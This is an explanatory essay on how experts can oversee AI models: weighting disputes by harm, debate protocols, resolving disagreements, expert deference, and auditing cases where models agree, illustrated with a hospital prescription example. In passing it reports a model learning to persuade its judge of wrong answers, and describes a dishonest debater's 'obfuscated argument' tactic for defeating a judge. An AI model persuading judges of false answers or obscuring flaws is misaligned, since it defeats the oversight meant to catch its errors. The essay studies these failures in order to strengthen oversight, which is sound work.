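The earlier rule of ranking cases by errors removed per hour also works across fields, once each error is weighted by its harm. For disputes between two answers, one of them right, the expected harm prevented per expert hour is

H × d × (1 − u) × (a + q − 1) / t.

H is the harm from one error, and d is the share of that harm that can still be prevented when the experts reach a verdict. u is the share of disputes that experts cannot settle, where the stronger model's answer stands. The experts are right with probability a, the stronger model is wrong with probability q, and a dispute takes t hours on average. Among the disputes that experts settle, a + q − 1 is the share in which they correct an error minus the share in which they overturn a right answer. If experts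 are right 80% of the time and the model is wrong in 40% of disputes, then for every 100 disputes they settle, they correct 32 errors and overturn 12 right answers, for a net gain of 20.

Suppose an organisation has 200 expert hours and the disputes below, and that verdicts always arrive in time. All the numbers are assumptions.

| Field | Disputes | Hours each | Model wrong | Expert right | Unsettled | Harm per error | Harm prevented per hour |
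|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual look-up | 2,000 | 0.1 | 30% | 98% | 2% | 1 | 2.7 |
| Software | 300 | 0.5 | 30% | 90% | 5% | 10 | 3.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 40 | 3 | 40% | 80% | 25% | 100 | 5.0 |

If the experts began with the disputes that are quickest to settle, they would spend all 200 hours on look-ups and prevent 549 units of harm. If they settled the science disputes first and spent the remaining 80 hours on software, they would settle at most 200 disputes instead of 2,000 but prevent 904 units of harm.

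The ranking depends on how often the experts are right. If they were right on 65% of the science disputes instead of 80%, an hour on science would prevent only 1.25 units of harm, and science would drop from first place to last. At 60%, an hour would prevent none, because the experts would be no more accurate than the stronger model. An operator should therefore spend some hours measuring the experts' accuracy before committing most of the budget to the hardest field.

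The rule also assumes that the same experts can work in every field. A chemist can't settle a dispute about billing software, so an organisation that already employs its experts should apply the rule separately to each group. If it is still deciding whom to hire, it can compare the harm prevented per dollar instead of per hour. A specialist who costs four times as much as a software developer would then need to prevent four times as much harm per hour to be worth hiring first.

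## What the expert is shown: debate and other ways of narrowing a disagreement

Suppose the hospital's two models check whether a patient can safely take clarithromycin, an antibiotic, with their other medicines. One answers "safe" and the other "unsafe", so the case goes to the pharmacist. The hospital can show the pharmacist any of the following:

| What the pharmacist sees | In this case | What the pharmacist has to do |
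|---|---|---|
| Two bare answers | "Safe" and "unsafe" | Review the whole prescription |
| Answers with reasons | One model writes that the patient has stopped taking simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The other writes that the two drugs together can damage muscle. | Check two arguments that don't address each other |
| A debate | The models reply to each other. They turn out to agree about the interaction but to have used different medication lists. | Read the exchange and decide who is right |
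| A single point of dispute | "Is the patient still taking simvastatin?" | Phone the patient |

An expert can answer a narrower question faster, but the verdict then depends more on whether the models found the right question. If both models overlooked the patient's kidney disease, a pharmacist who only phones the patient will miss it too, though one who reviews the whole prescription might notice it.

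### How a debate narrows a dispute

In their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues assumed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A model arguing for a false answer has to defend it wherever its opponent attacks, while the opponent needs only one flaw that the judge can recognise.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how debate might work for a large software change. One model writes the code and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version in a moment without reading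 the rest of the code.

In theory, the judge may have to read very little. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Debate is efficient with your time*, one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a computation of s steps, the judge needs to read only log₂(s) + 3 bits, which give the location of the disputed step, its result and its two inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. The debate takes one exchange instead of the 20 rounds needed for repeated halving, but the first debater has to write down the whole computation. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest one always finds the error.

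### Experiments with human and model judges

According to the review in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates in 2022 did not help people answer questions about long texts. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Without hidden text, it did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. The later successes may therefore be weak evidence that debate would help the pharmacist, who can see everything the models see.

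Carro and colleagues ran a new experiment with 507 people and no hidden text. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers over three turns of at most 100 words each. People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. Those who got a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

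This result is encouraging, but the effect is smaller than it looks. A coin toss would be right half the time, so just over half of the debate group's gain only brought it up to chance. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 percentage points, which could easily be luck with fewer than 100 people in each.

When Carro and colleagues combined several people's separate verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss their verdicts added nothing. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. An operator could therefore ask experts to rate their confidence and send low-confidence verdicts to a second expert.

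Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop might be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its tests, a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle was correct, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections as if they were evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it is easy to test whether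 the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims before adopting a debate procedure.

Where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. An operator might therefore get most of a debate's benefit by showing the expert each model's answer with one short critique from the other model.

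Questioning a single model can also expose false answers. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the right answers to 198 graduate-level science questions but argued for wrong ones. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, questioned it for up to 12 rounds and accepted the wrong answer 6.1% of the time, or 9.1% when Sonnet argued more strategically. These rates alone don't show how well Haiku could tell right answers from wrong ones, because a model that rejected every answer would score 0%.

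Most of these debaters were not trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain.

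Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar oversight protocol in production.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell fails if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported this problem after running debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They had already addressed several simpler tricks, such as using an ambiguous term and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy for this trick, designed for AI debaters, was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, about what it meant.

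They had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. In their simplest illustration, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography, has any prime factors. The honest debater can prove that it does without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a large number X and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, which is far too hard. If the honest debater says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

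Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through this example because one argument looks different from the other. They were more worried about a general method they had found for arguing dishonestly about physics questions. The dishonest debater chooses a plausible subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues for that subclaim in the same way, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, the argument will almost certainly contain false steps, but even the dishonest debater doesn't know where they are.

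Checking a few steps at random rarely lets an expert tell a flawed argument from a sound one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, an expert who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 900 for a 90% chance.

A debate can also produce a wrong verdict when nobody lies. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that framing can change how a person interprets truthful evidence.

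### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate changes what the honest side has to do. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the two debate that subclaim in the same way until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. If the prover can't find a bad estimate, the estimator wins.

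In the RSA example, an honest estimator could give each of the two claims a 50% chance. The dishonest prover doesn't know where the factors are, so it can't show that either estimate is wrong, and the estimator wins without having to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation.

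The drawback is that some sound arguments also lose. Suppose a sound argument has 100 steps and needs every one of them. If the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. The prover can correctly put each step at 100%, but the difference from 99% may be too small to win on. An argument that needs any 80 of 100 pieces of evidence would almost certainly be right under the same estimates. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if the prover can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its steps.

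An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and corrected the mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the stability condition further and relates it to fractional block sensitivity, a known measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs change its output.

It is hard to say how many real disputes have stable arguments on the correct side. The theorem rules out one way of cheating, but it doesn't give an expert a way to settle a question whose only known proof is long and fragile. If the prover loses, it means only that its argument was not good enough, so the operator should record the question as unsettled instead of accepting the opposite answer.

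### Letting the models look for the answer together

In a debate, a model that realises it is wrong has to keep arguing anyway. Jiang and colleagues let it change its mind. Their protocol, Disagreement Resolution, works as follows:

1. Each model answers the question separately and writes an argument. The discussion goes ahead only if the answers differ.
2. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the *crux*, the premise or step of reasoning that separates them.
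3. Each model rates its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. Each model writes a new argument.
5. If the answers now match, the discussion ends. If not, steps 2 to 4 repeat, for up to five turns.
6. A judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

The discussion can end with both models right ("truth consensus"), both wrong (the agreement trap), or still disagreeing ("disagreement collapse"). A debate always ends in disagreement because neither side can concede.

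Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They chose questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
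|---|---|
| Judge sees only the question and the options | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Coin toss between the two models' answers | 50.0% |
| Judge sees both models' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| Always take the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points, but these judges did no better than chance after a debate. It beat showing the judge two separate arguments by only 5 points, and it did slightly worse than always siding with the stronger model of the pair.

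An operator doesn't always know which model is stronger, so Jiang and colleagues also drew samples in which each model was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons and averaged about 59% accuracy, so the discussions contained some information about who was right. But on HLE, which had the hardest questions, it averaged only 43%, worse than choosing between the models at random.

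As tested, the protocol mainly lets models settle disputes between themselves. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, only 12 of 619 completed discussions ended with the models still disagreeing, and in almost all the others the judge adopted the answer the models had agreed on. The results therefore don't show that finding the crux helps a judge decide.

Disagreement Resolution may also suit human experts less than it suits weak judges. In a further test with the first pair of models, it beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but did about 3 points worse than debate with the two stronger judges. A pharmacist who can follow both arguments might learn more from the debate than from a negotiated answer.

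Jiang and colleagues assume that both models honestly follow instructions, and they write that their method and debate are similarly vulnerable to a model that doesn't. One model started with the right answer on every question, so the 62.1% is not evidence about errors the models share.

### The agreement trap

The reported accuracies imply that, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, more than a third of the disputes ended in the agreement trap. Calibration scores suggest that the models were about as confident when they moved to or kept a wrong answer as when they chose the right one, so their confidence was little help in spotting errors.

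When two models discuss a disagreement and settle on the wrong answer, they create a shared error, which the expert never sees if the system sends only disagreements. Suppose the hospital let its two models discuss their 10,080 disputed prescriptions and accepted whatever they agreed on. If a third of the discussions ended on the wrong answer, 3,360 errors would reach patients in addition to the 2,460 that the models already shared, for a total of 5,820. The hospital would do better to skip the discussion and use the stronger model's answers, which would leave 5,000 errors.

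The operator should therefore record each model's answer before any discussion and use those answers to decide which cases the expert reviews. The transcript of the discussion can still be useful, but a later agreement shouldn't take a case off the expert's list. The expert should also see the original answers, because an agreement looks more convincing to someone who doesn't know that one model changed its answer.

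Groups of judges can have the same problem. When Carro and colleagues made three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate and reach a joint verdict, the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels where two of the three copies started with the correct belief, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. But when panels of seven judges drawn from different models held discussions without having to agree, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Operators who want several verdicts on a dispute should still collect them separately before any discussion.

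### When experts defer to AI

People often rely on the AI, although this section has so far assumed that the expert weighs what the models provide. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants gave a first estimate, read an answer by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

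Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants who spent 20 minutes researching each question did no better than if they had accepted every answer. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

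Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model beat both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants did better when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and best when they exchanged none. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy improves the score, but people using it can't catch the model's mistakes on questions they don't understand.

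A smaller experiment with 192 people did test a simple form of debate. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. Reading arguments for both sides may have reduced the harm from consulting the model, but it didn't make people more accurate than the model alone.

None of these participants were selected for expertise in the subjects. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 people with medical training. It describes them all as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They were told the system was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90%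 on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked whether anything had changed.

Half the participants had to give their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. This is often recommended to prevent deference, but it didn't work here. On the last ten recordings, when the AI was failing, this group's final diagnoses were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial diagnoses were about as accurate as on earlier recordings, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. A model can also give up a correct answer when another model argues against it. The last ten recordings also came with images that didn't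 match the sound, so the wrong advice may not explain the whole drop.

An operator who asks experts to judge first should therefore keep the first verdict. If the expert changes it after seeing the models' answers, the operator can treat the change as a new disagreement and ask someone else. Keeping the first verdict matters more for disputes than for ordinary cases, because the models' advice is less accurate in disputes. The hospital's stronger model is right on 95% of all prescriptions but on only 75% of disputed ones, so a pharmacist who trusts it as much as usual will rely on it too heavily in a dispute.

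An expert who sees two conflicting answers at least cannot simply agree with "the AI". But if the expert knows which answer came from the better model, they can still defer to it, so the hospital should remove the models' names.

### Order, length and fatigue

Presentation can also favour one side. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier research found that taking turns can bias a judge towards the second speaker. They also ran each debate with the arguments in both orders. An operator can limit this kind of bias by randomising which answer comes first and giving both models the same word limit. To check for remaining bias, the operator can show some disputes to two experts, with the answers in opposite orders, and count how often the verdicts follow the order.

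Fatigue probably makes experts less reliable too, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Schlicker and colleagues expect it to make oversight harder in real clinics than in their laboratory, where participants could take a break halfway through. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, participants worried that staff using healthcare AI would have to be constantly vigilant, for example by cross-checking every area that a system highlights on a chest X-ray.

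Reviewing only disputes might reduce the inattention that comes from rarely finding errors. A pharmacist who finds an error by the stronger model in one case out of four has more reason to stay alert than one who finds an error in one out of twenty. But it also removes the easy cases that would give the pharmacist a rest. The hospital could check whether accuracy falls during a shift by mixing in disputes with known answers at the start and end and comparing how many the pharmacist gets right.

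## Checking the cases on which the models agree

Suppose the pharmacist settles all 10,080 disputed prescriptions without a mistake. The hospital then knows that only the weaker model was wrong on 7,540 of them and only the stronger model on 2,540. It doesn't know how often the models are wrong on the other 89,920 prescriptions, where they agree. If all the agreed answers were right, the stronger model's error rate would be 2.5%. With 2,460 shared errors it is 5%, and with 20,000 it would be 22.5%. The pharmacist's verdicts would be the same in all three situations.

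The verdicts do show which model is better. The weaker one makes 5,000 more mistakes however many errors the models share, because each shared error adds one to both totals. But someone has to check cases on which the models agree to find out how good either one is.

### Random audits

The simplest check is an audit, in which an expert reviews a random sample of agreed cases. About 2.7% of the hospital's agreed prescriptions are wrong, so a pharmacist who audits 300 will find about eight errors. That gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 1.2% to 5.2%, or roughly 1,000 to 4,700 shared errors in total. The precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on the number of reviews, so 300 would work about as well at a hospital with ten times as many prescriptions.

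An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If a share q of agreed cases is wrong, the chance that n random reviews find no error is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence. A clean audit of 300 cases therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 1%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews. If the audit does find errors, the limit is higher:

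| Errors found in n reviews | Upper limit on the error rate | Reviews needed to rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The operator should choose the number of reviews before starting. Suppose it plans 3,000, finds one error, and extends the audit to 4,700, passing the system if it finds no more. A system with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would pass this two-step test nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. A system also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. An audit of 3,000 cases has only a 22% chance of finding no errors if the true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, and a 74% chance if it is 0.01%.

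Audits need to cover more cases as models improve. The better pair of models described earlier are wrong on 1% and 0.5% of prescriptions, and about one in 460 of the prescriptions they agree on is wrong. An audit of 300 agreed prescriptions would find no errors about half the time, and the pharmacist would need to read about 3,700 to find eight errors.

The pharmacist's mistakes also matter more when errors are rare. If the pharmacist wrongly rejects 1% of right answers, an audit of the better models will put the error rate on agreed cases at about 1.2%, when the true rate is 0.2%. A second expert should check each error the pharmacist reports, which takes little time because there are few. Missed errors are harder to deal with, since a pharmacist who knows that two models agree has a reason to stop looking. The hospital can guard against this by mixing audited cases in with disputed ones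 and hiding the models' answers until the pharmacist has recorded a verdict.

### Dividing expert time between disputes and audits

Suppose the hospital has 2,000 hours of pharmacists' time and every review takes 30 minutes, whether or not the models agree. That is probably pessimistic, because most agreed prescriptions should be easier than disputed ones. The pharmacists can then review 4,000 prescriptions:

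| Agreed cases audited | Disputes reviewed | Errors corrected | 95% interval for the share of agreed cases that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 1,008 | Unknown |
| 300 | 3,700 | 940 | 1.2% to 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 783 | 1.8% to 3.9% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 334 | 2.2% to 3.4% |

The first 300 audits reduce the number of corrections by 68, but they provide the hospital's only information about nine-tenths of its prescriptions. Going from 1,000 audits to 3,000 reduces corrections by another 449 and narrows the interval by less than a percentage point. It makes sense to start with a few hundred audits and add more only if the result could change a decision. For example, if the hospital would stop using the models when more than 5% of agreed cases were wrong, 300 audits would be slightly too few to decide, but 1,000 would be enough.

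An operator that wanted only to measure the stronger model's error rate would instead read a little over three agreed cases for every disputed one, which gives the most precise estimate when both kinds take equally long to read. The model errs more often on disputed cases, but there are so many agreed cases that they account for most of the uncertainty in the overall estimate.

### Sampling more heavily where errors do more harm

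A simple random sample contains few of the cases where an error would be most dangerous. Suppose 5,000 of the agreed prescriptions are high-risk, judging by the patients' histories and the drugs involved. A random audit of 925 agreed prescriptions would include only about 51 of the high-risk ones. With about the same number of reviews, the hospital could instead audit one in 10 of the high-risk prescriptions and one in 200 of the rest.

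The hospital must then weight each error by the number of prescriptions its sample represents:

| Group | Agreed cases | Audited | Errors found | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 5,000 | 500 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Other | 84,920 | 425 | 11 | 200 | 2,200 |
| All | 89,920 | 925 | 31 | | 2,400 |

Without the weights, the hospital would extrapolate from 31 errors in 925 reviews to about 3,010 shared errors. That is a quarter too many, because high-risk cases are overrepresented in the sample. The weights make the estimate unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many such samples. The tradeoff is less precision about ordinary prescriptions, where one more error in the sample raises the estimate by 200.

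The gain is a better estimate of harm. If a high-risk error does 100 times as much damage as any other, the estimated 200 high-risk errors account for 90% of the damage. The hospital based its estimate of 200 on 20 errors it found, whereas the simple random audit would have found about two.

The weights work only if the hospital fixes each case's chance of selection in advance and gives no case a chance of zero. A pharmacist who picks suspicious prescriptions by hand may find more errors, but the hospital can't calculate a total from them. Likewise, if two models make the same mistake about one drug, the pharmacist should check every other prescription involving that drug and correct any errors, but leave the additional errors found this way out of the estimate.

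### Estimating shared errors from disputes alone

Since audits take expert time, an operator might try to estimate the number of shared errors from the disputes instead. Ecologists use a similar method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch 100 fish in a pond, mark them, release them, and later catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch have marks, the first catch was about a fifth of the pond's fish, so the pond holds about 500. The two catches must be independent, and the estimate will be too low if some fish avoid every net.

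For two models, a right answer corresponds to a catch, and a shared error to a fish that escaped both nets. If the models' errors are independent,

(both wrong) × (both right) = (only the weaker wrong) × (only the stronger wrong).

For the hospital, the right-hand side is 7,540 × 2,540, and the two unknown numbers on the left add up to 89,920. Solving the equation gives 213 shared errors, less than a tenth of the true 2,460. The estimate is too low because each model is more likely to get a prescription wrong when the other does. The equation would also hold if both models were wrong on 89,707 cases and both right on 213, so even this estimate assumes that the models are usually right.

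An audit quickly reveals the mistake. If there were only 213 shared errors, the pharmacist would find fewer than one on average in 300 random reviews, but actually finds about eight.

With more models, a statistician can fit more elaborate versions of this calculation, the best known of which is the Dawid–Skene method. It estimates each model's error rate from the pattern of agreement among all of them. Like the simpler version, it assumes that errors are independent once the true answer is known. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on how often two models accept the same false claim. On a set of film reviews, the measured rate exceeded this limit for about two-thirds of the pairs, because the method had counted shared errors as evidence that the models were right.

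Statisticians have tried to drop the independence assumption by modelling how errors overlap. Researchers have used such models in medical testing for decades, but *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) notes that models with different assumptions about the overlap can fit the same data well and still give different estimates of the tests' accuracy. More unlabelled cases won't show which assumption is right.

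### How diagnostic testing dealt with the same problem

Medical researchers once evaluated new tests in much the same way as an operator who checks only the cases on which models disagree. In this method, called *discrepant analysis*, they compared a new test with an older, imperfect one, used a third test to settle the cases on which the two differed, and treated all the agreed results as correct. They used it to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia. Hadgu (1996) pointed out in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the method makes a new test look more accurate than it is, even when the third test is perfect.

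The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) illustrates the problem with an example of 220 people. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them and disagree on 9. A perfect third test agrees with the new test on 8 of those 9. If researchers correct the older test's results in those 8 cases and leave the rest unchanged, its agreement with the new test rises from 95.9% to 99.5%.

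Both tests were wrong about 7 of the 211 people on whom they agreed. The new test actually misses 7 of the 51 patients, or 14%. The older test also misses six of those seven, so the tests agree on those six and the errors are not corrected. In the corrected results, the new test therefore appears to miss only 1 patient in 46, or 2%.

Settling disputes this way can only raise the new test's score, because it can turn disputes into agreements but never the reverse. The FDA notes that even a coin toss would raise the score. Tossing a coin for each of the nine disputes would raise agreement to 98% on average. An operator makes the same mistake if it replaces disputed answers with expert verdicts and then scores a model against the finished output. Scored this way, the hospital's stronger model would appear to be wrong on 2.5% of prescriptions instead of 5%.

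The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the cases on which tests disagree. It recommends applying the best available test to all of those cases and a random sample of the cases on which they agree, then adjusting the calculation for the unequal sampling. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits the idea to Meier (1998) and shows how to calculate accuracy and confidence intervals from such data without assuming that the tests err independently.

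Umemneku Chikere and colleagues are more cautious and write that researchers still need to establish whether checking a sample of agreements removes the bias. Their concern is reasonable when the third test is imperfect, as in the designs they describe. If it makes the same mistakes as the first two, it will confirm their shared errors. An operator who audits agreed cases with a third language model instead of an expert faces the same problem.

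Researchers who follow this advice keep such verdicts out of their accuracy figures. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared two tests for respiratory infections on 1,482 swabs. They used a third test on the swabs on which the two disagreed and reported the results, but did not use those results to decide which of the original tests was wrong.

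The FDA also warns that agreement depends on the mix of cases. If its example had four times as many healthy people and the tests performed as before, agreement would rise from 95.9% to 97.5%. A hospital whose disagreement rate falls should therefore check whether its prescriptions have become easier.

### Contradictions that prove a shared error

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without expert labels, that two models share some errors. The operator asks each model separately about two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and the operator knows this without knowing which claim is false. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, a lower limit on how often the models accept the same false claim.

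Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of these, both models also accept the true claim. The consistency floor is 6%, while the actual rate of shared errors is 10%. The consistency check misses the other four because at least one model rejected the true claim. If both models accept the false claim "larger" and reject the true claim "smaller", their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth.

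Gorbett and colleagues proved that no analysis of unlabelled answers can find these consistent shared errors without further assumptions. If someone swapped which claim in a pair was true, the models' answers would stay the same, but an answer both models had got right would become a shared error. Unlabelled answers provide an upper limit on the rate of shared errors, which is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, but this limit is too high to be useful. For models' written answers, the median limit was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while the median rate of shared errors was between 2% and 33%.

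The share of shared errors that the floor catches depends on the models. For written answers, it was 71% to 98% across four datasets, partly because the models tended to answer "yes" to everything. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the share was as low as 5%, because the probes rarely contradicted themselves. A developer who trains models to be consistent could therefore lower the floor without removing any shared errors.

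The hospital could ask each model whether a patient can safely take two drugs together and, in a separate prompt, whether the combination would be dangerous. If both models often answered "yes" to both questions, the hospital would have good reason to distrust their agreement before paying for any audits. If they never did, it would still need the audits. It would also need to word the questions carefully, because the proof fails if the two claims in a pair can both be true or both be false.

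### Ranking agreed cases by risk

The consistency floor doesn't show which of the other agreed cases contain errors. To look for them, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' internal activations. The detector takes the claims that both models' probes accept and ranks them by how likely they are to be false. Its score is the chance that it ranks a shared error above a correct agreement, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

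| Method | Expert labels needed for the ranking | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same dataset | Yes, from the same kind of case | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Detector trained on other datasets | Yes, from elsewhere | 0.64 to 0.66 |
| How close the less certain probe came to rejecting the claim | None | 0.71 to 0.77 |

The ranges cover two kinds of probe. On the kind where the detector scored 0.82, 31% to 48% of the claims it ranked in the top tenth were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. Auditing the top-ranked claims would be far more productive, but only if the operator already has expert labels for the same kind of case. The detector was much less reliable on new datasets, and it did worse than guessing for 67 of 428 combinations of models and dataset.

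The method in the last row needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Reviewing the top tenth of its ranking found shared errors at about 2.3 times the rate of random review. If that ratio held for the hospital, 300 reviews would find about 19 errors instead of 8. Operators can use these methods only on models whose activations they can read, which rules out most commercial models.

The second model added nothing to the detector. A detector trained on the better model's activations alone did slightly better than one trained on both models' activations, and a probe trained to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90. The useful signal is therefore each model's own uncertainty, and comparing the two models' answers discards it.

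An operator that audits only the highest-ranked cases will learn nothing about the rest. A better plan is to use the ranking to set each case's chance of selection, for example one in 20 for the top tenth and one in 500 for the others, and to weight the errors as before. The audit then finds more errors if the ranking is good, and if the ranking is useless or misleading, the estimate of total errors is less precise but still unbiased.

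### Combining expert labels with model judgements

An audit uses only the cases an expert has read. *Prediction-powered inference* also uses a model's judgements of the cases the expert has not read. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) explains the method and works out how much expert time it can save.

Suppose an operator wants to know how often a model answers correctly. A second model, acting as judge, marks 90% of 10,000 answers as right. On a random sample of 200 other answers, an expert marks 84% as right and the judge marks 89%. The judge overstates accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the estimate is 90% − 5% = 85%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the expert's grades correct for the judge's bias. A bad judge only makes it less precise. A refined version gives an uninformative judge less weight and, with the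 right weighting, is never less precise than the expert's grades alone.

How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its marks and the expert's. With unlimited judge marks, each expert label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. A correlation of 0.5 makes 300 labels worth 400, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth about 1,600.

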